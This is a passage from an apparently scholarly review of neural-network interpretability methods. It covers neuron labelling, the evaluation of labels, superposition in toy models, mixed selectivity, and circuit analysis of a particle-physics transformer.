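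A label can be useful even when its IoU is low, because a unit can detect an object fairly well while marking its outline poorly. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later replaced the human annotations with a segmentation model, a second network that marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears. In a network called VGG-16, they found a unit that matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. VGG-16 had learned to recognise scenes such as runways and hangars, without any labels for airplanes. The unit's highest activation in each image separated photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where 50% is chance, on a dataset that VGG-16 had not trained on.

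### Rotating the layer

Finding 40 objects among 256 units doesn't show that single units are easier to interpret than combinations of units. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random combinations were as interpretable as single units. If so, almost any direction in the layer, meaning any weighted combination of its units, might match some concept, and a unit would match one only because it too is a direction.

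Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They multiplied the 256 activations at each position by a random rotation matrix Q, which replaced every unit with a weighted combination of all 256. They then labelled the combinations the same way as the original units.

Multiplying by the transpose of Q reverses the rotation, so the whole layer's mutual information with any concept stays the same. A network that undoes the rotation before its next layer gives the same answers as the original. But rotating the layer reduced the number of different concepts that matched a unit by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

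The later layers can also classify images without the original units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

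This is good evidence for reading single units in these networks. Both sets of directions had the same number of chances to match the same 1,197 concepts, so a larger search cannot explain the difference. The remaining fifth of the matches shows roughly how many concepts an arbitrary set of directions can match.

The experiment also shows why an analyst shouldn't judge a label only from the images that activate a unit most. Some rotated units seemed to respond consistently to heads in their top images, but their IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the original head units.

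However, the rotation shows only that units match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of units do. A well-chosen combination might match them better still. The principal component that followed particle count in Vent and colleagues' jet classifier was a combination of this kind.

### Labels without training

A unit can also match a concept without having learned anything. A filter with random weights usually responds more to some colours and patterns than to others, so an untrained unit might pass the cut-off for "red" or "striped". Bau and colleagues therefore included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they labelled. They plotted its matches beside those of the trained networks, but did not state or discuss how many there were.

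When AlexNet was trained on Places, units matching objects and parts began to appear in its last convolutional layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Training probably produced these matches, since they were largely absent at the start. The evidence is weaker for colours and textures, because those are the labels a random filter is most likely to receive. There is some evidence that training affects colour matches too. A network trained to colour grey photographs, which never received colour as an input, had almost no units that matched colours.

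Matches in an untrained network would also weaken the conclusion from the rotation. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so units differ from other directions even before training. Each unit's activation map tends to be zero over much of an image and positive in a few patches, whereas a rotated unit mixes 256 such maps. Rotation could therefore reduce the number of matches in an untrained network too. If the reduction were proportionally similar, the 80% fall in the trained network would reflect the network's design rather than training tending to give concepts their own units. Rotating an untrained network would settle this, but the published rotations all use trained ones.

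Training methods affect how well units match concepts. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet sharply reduced the number of matched concepts, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's activations. If so, single units are less suitable for analysis in networks that use it.

Random controls also matter for newer methods such as sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes 2026 experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues kept these directions close to their random starting values. The resulting autoencoders still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score for a labelled direction is therefore weak evidence that training found it,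 unless a random version scores much lower.

### Describing a unit with a formula

A single concept may be too simple to describe a unit. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead search for logical formulas that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". One unit responded to "(water or river) and not blue".

Suppose that a unit is on at 100 positions, of which 45 are water, 45 are river and 10 are neither, and that water and river each cover 100 positions, with no overlap. The unit's IoU with "water" is 45/155, or 0.29, and its IoU with "water or river" is 90/210, or 0.43. If 90 of the water or river positions where the unit is off are blue, and none of the positions where it is on are, then its IoU with "(water or river) and not blue" is 90/120, or 0.75.

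Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which give about 12 billion formulas of length three if each additional concept can be joined with "and", "or" or "and not", although some are equivalent. Testing them all would take too long, so they used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with one more concept, and again keeps the ten best. This can miss the best formula, because it may begin with a shorter formula that scored too low to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes an exact search that avoids this problem.

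Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One unit was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05 when the label was a single concept. A ten-concept formula raised its IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to many kinds of sports field but not to football fields.

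Some improvement was inevitable, because a search that allows ten concepts also includes every formula with one. The larger search also has more chances to fit accidental patterns in the images, and this would still be true if the search were guaranteed to find the best formula. Scoring the formulas on new images, or running the same search on rotated units, would show how much of the 68% improvement is not due to such patterns.

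Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they mixed unrelated concepts. Sampling error alone could change the 31% figure by about eight percentage points in either direction.

The formulas alone would have exaggerated how often units mix unrelated concepts. One unit's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", but Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit responded to vertical rails, a concept missing from the dataset. Of the 88 units they judged meaningful, 28 had formulas like this one, whose words had no obvious connection. Another 50 had formulas with clearly related words, and the remaining 10 responded to a more specific version of a concept.

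A clear label does not show that a unit improves the network's answers. In the image network, the better a formula fit a unit, the more accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated that unit, with a correlation of 0.31. Mu and Andreas also examined a language network that decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. There the correlation was −0.60. The units that were easiest to describe followed crude rules, such as treating the word "man" in only the first sentence as a sign of contradiction.

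Both of these labelling methods also ignore most of a unit's activity. A thresholded unit that is on at only 0.5% of positions has an entropy of 0.045 bits, so no concept can share more information with it than that. The unit's full range of activations may contain much more. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extend the formulas to lower activations by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and searching for a formula for each.

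### Choosing a specific description

Logical formulas still depend on a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, use ordinary phrases instead. Their method, MILAN, represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. It then looks for a description d that has high pointwise mutual information with this set of images, E:

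pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. Ordinary mutual information is the average of the pointwise values over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In the earlier example of a neuron that agrees with a variable on 80% of inputs, each agreeing pair has a pointwise value of 0.68 bits and each disagreeing pair has −1.32 bits, so the weighted average is 0.278 bits.

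Subtracting log p(d) favours specific descriptions. A phrase such as "animals" fits many units, so it says little about any one of them. But the subtraction can also favour strange phrases that people almost never use. Hernandez and colleagues found that it discouraged common words such as "the" and made the descriptions ungrammatical. They therefore multiply log p(d) by 0.2 before subtracting it. The probabilities below are invented to show the effect, and the scores use natural logarithms:

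| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Pointwise mutual information | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.79 | −0.60 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.2 | 0.001 | 5.30 | −0.23 |
| "hooves verdant near" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −4.14 |

Choosing the most probable description would give "animals", unweighted pointwise mutual information would give the nonsense phrase, and the weighted score gives "grass near animals". As a further safeguard, MILAN applies the weighted score only to up to 50 descriptions that are already likely for the images.

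Two trained models supply the probabilities. To train them, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. They used BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to compare MILAN's descriptions with people's. On four networks left out of training, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38. Using p(d|E) alone gave 0.27 to 0.34, so accounting for how common a description is raised the score on every network, though by only 0.01 on one.

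Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25, and Mu and Andreas's formulas scored only 0.01 to 0.03, even though formulas fit the units' activations better than single concepts do. These scores measure how closely a label matches people's wording, which is different from how well it fits the unit. They also favour MILAN, which was trained on descriptions of the same kind.

A better captioning model may matter more than pointwise mutual information. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average score of 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, an image captioner. MILAN also describes mixed units poorly. Its description of a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

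Unlike the measurements made on physics networks, MILAN's pointwise mutual information compares a description with a set of images that already activate the unit, so it does not measure how the unit responds to other images that fit the description. If a unit responded only to black dogs and MILAN labelled it a dog unit, the procedure would not test the unit on white dogs.

### Testing the scores

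*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 scores can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. One example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An analyst who looked only at the images that activate the unit would accept "animal" as a perfect label, because they all show animals. "Dog" would also seem perfect to an analyst who looked only at the dog images, since both activate the unit. IoU gives 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet".

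Their two tests start with a concept that describes a unit well and damage its labels. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs marked as showing the concept. The extra labels test marks random additional inputs until there are twice as many. Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues counted the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale where the highest possible score is 1. They averaged the results over eight settings with image and language networks:

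| Score | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| Share of top-activating inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Percentage agreement | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

To pass, a score had to exceed 90% in both tests and in similar tests with idealised units. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, IoU, cosine similarity and two scores designed for rare categories. Rare concepts cause most of the failures, because scores such as percentage agreement barely change when a rare concept gains or loses labels.

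The fourth score in the table fails completely because extra labels can never lower the share of top-activating inputs that show the concept. For the same reason, people who see only those inputs cannot tell that a label is too broad. The 71% approval of Network Dissection's labels came from this kind of evaluation. Mixing the top inputs with an equal number of random ones did not solve the problem, since even Pearson correlation then fell for only 60.3% of units when labels were added.

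Oikarinen and colleagues call the weighted pointwise score borderline, because it passed with some settings and not with others. They also compared the scores on units with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Pearson correlation did best at 0.88. IoU reached 0.81, weighted pointwise mutual information 0.80, and rank correlation only 0.09.

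Ordinary mutual information was not among the 18 scores, but we can calculate how it would change in an idealised case. If a unit is on for exactly the 1% of inputs that show a concept, the normalised mutual information is 1. It falls to 0.58 if half of the labels are removed and to 0.57 if the original number of labels is doubled, so it is sensitive to both missing and extra labels. Without normalisation, the value falls from 0.081 bits to 0.035 with missing labels and 0.061 with extra ones. For a concept that appears in one input out of 10,000, doubling the labels would lower the unnormalised value by only 0.0002 bits, too little to count as a fall in these tests.

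Mutual information can be high whether a unit activates more or less when a dog is present, so an analyst who uses it to rank labels also needs to check the sign of the correlation before calling the unit a dog detector.

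## Why one neuron can respond to several unrelated features

Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of the units they inspected mixed unrelated concepts, and one unit examined with MILAN responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this effect in networks small enough to analyse completely. Neurons can also mix features for other reasons, and the resulting activations can look identical.

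### Storing more features than dimensions

The toy network receives a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n features into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

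Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

summed over the features and the training inputs. The importance I_i represents how much a feature matters to the task.

Suppose only feature i is present, with a value of 1, and the bias b is zero. The sum for another feature j is then W_j · W_i, which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. Only m directions can be at right angles to each other, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others and cause false readings, called interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never lowers its loss by representing more than m features. The ReLU changes this because it replaces negative false readings with zero.

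### Two features with opposite signs

The simplest case has two features and one hidden number, with W = [1, −1]. The hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the reconstructions are max(0, h) and max(0, −h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Reconstructed x₁ | Reconstructed x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect unless both features are present. When both are, each feature's reconstructed value is too low by the smaller of the two true values. If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other, the average loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6.

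The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the average value of the second, which gives an average loss of I₂(p/3 − p²/4). For rare features, the loss from sharing is much smaller because it is proportional to p² rather than p. If the features are equally important and each is present on 5% of inputs, the loss is 0.0008 from sharing and 0.016 from storing only the first feature.

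If the two features are equally important, sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 16%. Sharing then risks errors in the important feature to preserve the unimportant one, so the two must coincide less often. These thresholds assume weights of 1 and −1 and no bias in the shared solution. Adjusting the weights and bias could only widen the range of p in which sharing is better.

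Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first, and with p between 1% and 100%. The second feature was either dropped, stored in the shared dimension or given the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes at least one more possibility, from Tom McGrath's exact calculation for the version without a bias. Two common, important features can each receive a weight near 0.71, so the hidden number represents their sum and the network cannot separate them.

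### Larger toy networks

The network had two hidden dimensions and five features of different importance to represent. When all five features were always present, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

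To describe such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the average stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the networks stored most features in opposite pairs.

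Which features share a dimension depends partly on which occur together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks tended to represent features that always appeared together at right angles, where they could not interfere. They tended to use opposite directions for features that never appeared together. This could explain why the features in a mixed neuron seem unrelated. Dog faces and cupcakes rarely appear in the same photograph, so a network could represent both with one neuron with little interference, but nobody has shown that this is why MILAN's unit responded to both.

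In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the limits of such storage with colours. They represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120° apart. A dark red with red, green and blue values of (1/3, 0, 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values of (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no method of reading the point can distinguish the two. If at most two of the three values can be above zero, the salmon pink is impossible and each point corresponds to only one colour.

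The toy network's way of reading features fails when too many are present at once. If features are simply on or off and their directions are spread out evenly enough, a layer of d neurons can provably identify every combination of up to roughly √d active features. If the combinations are random and a small chance of failure is acceptable, the limit rises to roughly d/log n, where n is the total number of features.

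### From directions to neurons

We can't learn much about single neurons from the first toy network, because its hidden layer has no activation function. Rotating the hidden numbers and adjusting W to match would not change the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes the neurons different from other directions.

They trained this version with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, every neuron represented one feature and the network did not represent the rest. When features were present on 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to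 a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has a different pair, each neuron responds to four features.

A weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the network. Elhage and colleagues found that training bypasses it when possible, for instance by using positive biases to keep the neurons where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features that could be positive or negative. Each feature needs two neurons, one for each sign, so its 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. When features were present on 30% of inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons mixed many unimportant features, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

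Many neurons in this network had one "primary" feature with a large weight and several "secondary" features with smaller weights. The highest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from the primary feature, so an analyst who looked only at those activations would think the neuron had a single meaning.

### The effect on mutual information

Suppose that an "or" neuron, like the one in the two-coin example, fires when any of k independent features is present, and that each feature is present on 5% of inputs. Each further feature lowers the neuron's normalised score with any one of them:

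| Features that make the neuron fire | Inputs on which it fires | Chance that a given one is present when it fires | Bits shared with that feature | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 0.286 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 51% | 0.189 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 22% | 0.114 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 12% | 0.069 | 0.13 |

The neuron with five features fires whenever one of them is present and at no other time. Each of the five labels is therefore correct but incomplete, and an analyst who expected a good label to score near 1 would reject them all.

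The score alone cannot distinguish this neuron from a noisy one. A neuron that always fires when feature A is present, and fires at random on 18.5% of the other inputs, has the same joint probabilities with A as the five-feature neuron, so it also scores 0.24. An analyst who looks only at the score could therefore mistake the five-feature neuron's responses to the other four features for false alarms.

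One way to tell a neuron with two features, A and B, from a noisy neuron is to remove every input that shows A and search again. For the two-feature neuron, the score with B rises from 0.52 to 1, because B is the only remaining reason for it to fire. For the noisy neuron, no other variable would score above chance. The search can still fail if the neuron's other features are missing from the analyst's list of designed variables.

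A neuron's score also depends on how the analyst bins its activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + 0.3B, where A and B are each 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If "on" means an activation above 0.5, the neuron is on exactly when A is present, and it scores 1 with A. If "on" means any activation above zero, it scores only 0.52 with A and the same with B. If the analyst gives each of the four possible activations its own bin, it scores 0.71 with each feature. Network Dissection used a high threshold, while Amjad and colleagues used zero for ReLU neurons, so the same neuron could get quite different descriptions from the two methods.

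### A mixed neuron without superposition

The opposite-sign neuron's activation is A − B. If each feature is either on or off, and is on for 5% of inputs, the activation shares 0.262 bits with A, which is 91% of A's entropy. Its normalised score with A is 0.66, well below 1, mainly because the activation also carries information about B.

A layer with two neurons could instead compute A + B and A − B. The directions for A and B are then at right angles, but neither lies along a single neuron. Half the sum of the two activations is exactly A, and half their difference is B. The layer represents two features in two dimensions, so this is not superposition. But its second neuron has the same activations as the neuron in the toy network, so it also scores 0.66 with A. Any statistic computed from that neuron and the two features would be the same in both cases.

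The difference lies in the rest of the layer. When A − B is zero, either both features are present or neither is, and the other neuron's value distinguishes the two cases. In the one-dimensional network, nothing distinguishes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore defines superposition by the directions of features rather than by the responses of neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, researchers would have to recover more features than there are neurons, not just list neurons with mixed labels.

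The choice of decoder affects the count. With A and B each present on 5% of inputs, the toy network's ReLU explains about 95% of the variance of each feature from A − B alone. The best linear formula explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore underestimate how well a layer represents a feature.

A neuron can also come to respond to several unrelated features by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights can favor the same neuron for several features, and training with noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can preserve this overlap. They demonstrated the effect in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

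Such coincidences are common even in wide layers, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. If each of 20 features begins closest to one of 100 neurons at random, the probability that at least two share a neuron is 87%. Training may separate them later, so this is not the probability that the trained layer has a mixed neuron.

A sparsity penalty can either stop features from sharing neurons or help to keep them together, so adding one does not guarantee that single neurons will be readable. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalising the absolute sizes of the hidden activations, although this raised the loss. In the networks that Lecomte and colleagues studied, sparsity penalties helped to keep features on the same neuron even when they had no need to share.

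Retraining the network from different starting weights might help to show whether two features share a neuron by chance or for lack of space. If they share it by chance, each would usually be paired with a different feature in the new network. If they share it for lack of space, some pairings might recur, because pairings in the toy networks depended on which features occurred together. This test would be suggestive at best, since pairings of features with no strong relation could also change under superposition.

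Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour for each of them. A neuron that responds to dogs and cupcakes would not qualify if later layers used it only to recognise dogs. Showing that a neuron meets this definition requires evidence from interventions as well as mutual information, and it still does not explain why the neuron responds to both concepts.

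### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists also find neurons that respond to more than one thing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a well-known human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Whether this neuron mixes two features or represents one, such as the cast of the show, depends on which designed variables an experimenter tests.

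Mixed selectivity, where a neuron responds to a combination of variables, can be useful even when there are plenty of neurons. Suppose a later neuron has to detect when exactly one of two binary variables, A and B, is 1. It cannot do this with a weighted sum of two neurons that copy A and B respectively. If a third neuron outputs AB, which is 1 only when both variables are 1, the weighted sum A + B − 2AB gives the right answer in all four cases. The third neuron adds a dimension to the group's activity, whereas a neuron that computed A + B would not.

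According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found this kind of non-linear mixing in recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The activity reached the maximum number of dimensions possible for the task, but only after they enlarged the population of neurons by resampling. A simulated population with the same noise, in which each neuron responded to one variable, did not reach that maximum.

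The extra dimensions can make the original variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015) calculated how accurately one could recover two stimuli from the activity of neurons that each responded to a weighted average of them. Mixing the stimuli this way reduced accuracy more than either halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling the variance of their activity relative to its mean.

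Superposition fits more features into a limited number of dimensions and relies on most features being absent at any time. Mixed selectivity increases the number of dimensions the activity occupies, and the variables in these experiments have a value on every trial. The quantities that L5N10 combines in Roxlo and Reece's network also have a value in every event, which is another reason to say that neuron has mixed selectivity.

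### When a random direction looks meaningful

People can also see a clear meaning where there is none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons and random directions. They found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. The rotated units that seemed to detect heads in Bau and colleagues' image network are a similar case.

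Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the inputs furthest along almost any direction are likely to include several of the same kind. Coherent top examples show that the layer groups similar inputs together, but they are weak evidence that a particular neuron represents what those inputs have in common. The proper test is to have people judge the neuron's top examples alongside those of random directions in the same layer, without knowing which are which.

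Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the apparent meaning of a neuron could change with the dataset, as it would for a mixed neuron. Suppose a neuron fires when A or B is present, and A appears in 5% of a dataset's inputs but B in only 0.1%. The neuron's normalised score is 0.97 with A and 0.07 with B, so "A" looks like an almost perfect label. If the frequencies were reversed, "B" would look almost perfect instead, even though the neuron had not changed. A label can therefore be only partly right whether its score is high or low, and an analyst should test it on a dataset in which other features are common.

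### How much does superposition explain?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a "widely accepted explanation" for mixed features, and Barez and colleagues also give it as a cause of polysemantic neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that there is "ample evidence" of superposition in practice. They cite the word "tie", whose vector representation is roughly a sum of separate directions for meanings such as clothing and the results of competitions. They also cite the finding that sparse autoencoders can break the activations of language models into directions that people can interpret.

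*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* is more cautious. It accepts that superposition produces mixed neurons in toy networks, but notes that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and chance each contribute in a trained model. This seems the better reading of the evidence. The example of "tie" shows that a representation can be a sum of several meanings, but that would also be true if their directions did not overlap. Interpretable directions from a sparse autoencoder are not conclusive either, because Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random autoencoders scored well.

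Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results would generalise, but they noted that the toy networks reproduce some patterns in real ones. For example, the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, rises with depth. Superposition would predict this if later layers represent rarer features, which seems likely because floppy ears are less common than edges. But Elhage and colleagues did not measure how rare the features in those layers were, and the trend may have other explanations.

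Recent experiments show how easily researchers can misread even a small network. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so the researchers concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's design had accidentally mixed the features together in its training target. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

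Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a version without the mixing and found that the result depended on the loss. With squared errors, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, it shared its neurons among all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The networks of Elhage and colleagues shared neurons even with squared errors, so the task matters as well as the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, and neither result shows directly whether that loss would lead to sharing.

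Kong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a shortage of neurons causes mixing. They split neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks in formal logic, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where there were the most features per neuron. These results fit the idea that the original networks had too few neurons. But a neuron with fewer connections also has fewer inputs to mix, which alone could lower the polysemanticity measures.

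The toy networks give some reason to expect that physics classifiers use less superposition for the quantities physicists usually test. Missing momentum, jet width and particle count have a value in every event or jet, and the toy networks did not use superposition for features that were always present. A classifier could still use it for rarer patterns, such as an unusual arrangement of particles in a jet, and physicists are least likely to have designed variables for those patterns.

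## Reading directions, attention heads and sparse features in physics networks

If several features can share a neuron, other parts of the network may be easier to interpret than single neurons. Two studies from 2026 test this idea on transformers trained on particle data. One examines attention heads, which pass information between particles, and directions in the layers around them. The other trains a second network to find directions that are active on only a few events. An older method compares the classifier's decisions with designed variables, without examining the inside of the classifier.

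### Sixteen attention heads

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly trained a transformer with about 1.3 million parameters to separate top-quark jets from jets started by gluons or lighter quarks, and it reached an AUC of 0.979. The jets had transverse momenta between 550 and 650 GeV. At these momenta, the three quarks from a top quark's decay (a bottom quark and two from a W boson) end up in a single jet, often as three dense clusters of particles, or "prongs".

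A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each particle, 128 in this network, and each layer adds to those numbers. An attention head calculates a set of weights for each particle, uses them to average information from all the particles in the jet, and adds the result to the particle's list. This network is a Particle Transformer, in which the weights also depend on properties of each pair of particles, such as their angular separation and combined mass. It has four layers with four attention heads each, followed by two "class attention" layers that gather the particles' information for the final classification.

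The network multiplies each head's output by a learned factor, so Rai and Ganguly could remove a head by setting its factor to zero. They measured the effect on the logit difference, which is the log probability of "top" minus the log probability of "not top". Removing the most important head, in the first layer, lowered the average logit difference for top jets by 1.49. They kept the six heads whose removal lowered it most: two in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. Researchers call such a subset a circuit if it is responsible for a particular behaviour.

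With the other ten heads removed, the AUC was 0.953, or 97.3% of the full network's. That percentage overstates how much performance remains, because guessing would already give 51% of the full AUC. The six heads put 4.7% of top and background pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% for the full network.

Rai and Ganguly tested 200 random sets of six heads, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit, which puts it at the 96th percentile. If the sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would do at least as well. They accept that the circuit is better than a typical set but not unique, and they did not test whether a smaller circuit would be enough.

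The paper does not report the AUC with all sixteen heads removed, so it is unclear how much of the circuit's performance comes from the heads. A linear classifier trained on the average of the particles' lists in each jet, taken before any attention, reaches an AUC of 0.918, while the network with only its most important head reaches 0.868.

When the jets are split into thirds by mass, the circuit's AUC within each third is between 0.85 and 0.87, against 0.92 to 0.95 for the full network. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the circuit keeps 80% to 83% of the full network's performance within each third, compared with 94% overall. The six heads therefore seem better at using mass than at the rest of the task.

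Rai and Ganguly trained the network five times and found the same six heads each time, which they take as evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on the starting weights. This agreement is puzzling because the four heads in a layer have the same design, so only their starting weights determine which one takes which role. If the starting weights were independent, the chance that the same first-layer head would be the most important in all five networks is 1 in 256, so the five runs may have shared their starting weights.

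The test for redundancy has a similar problem. For the two first-layer heads, the published figures imply damage of 1.51 and 0.73 when each is removed alone, but only 0.73 when both are removed. Redundancy can't explain this, because removing both of two duplicates should do at least as much damage as removing either. In all four pairs from the same layer, removing both heads does the same damage, to within rounding, as removing only the less important one. The most likely explanation is that the code removed only one head of each pair.

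### Path patching

Ablation doesn't show which heads work together. Path patching investigates this by running the network on an ordinary (clean) input and an altered (corrupted) one. The analyst copies one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculates how much of the difference this restores:

direct effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the direct effect is (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6. To trace a path between two heads, the analyst copies the earlier head's output in the same way and measures how much the later head's output changes.

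Rai and Ganguly corrupted jets by replacing their particles with those of other jets. The most important head, in the first layer, had a direct effect of +4.25. The other first-layer head and the three second-layer heads had negative effects, from −1.13 to −2.95, and the fourth-layer head had an effect of +0.71. Altering the most important head changed the later heads' outputs more than altering the other first-layer head did. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the first layer provides the signal, the second relays it and the fourth reads it out.

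The direct effects are weak evidence for this account. The average logit difference was 0.021 in the clean run and 0.089 in the corrupted run, so the corruption hardly changed it, probably because both averages included top and background jets. A direct effect of 4.25 means that the patch moved the average from 0.089 past the clean value to −0.200, over three times as far from the clean value as before. Dividing by the small difference between the runs, −0.068, also makes every effect look large.

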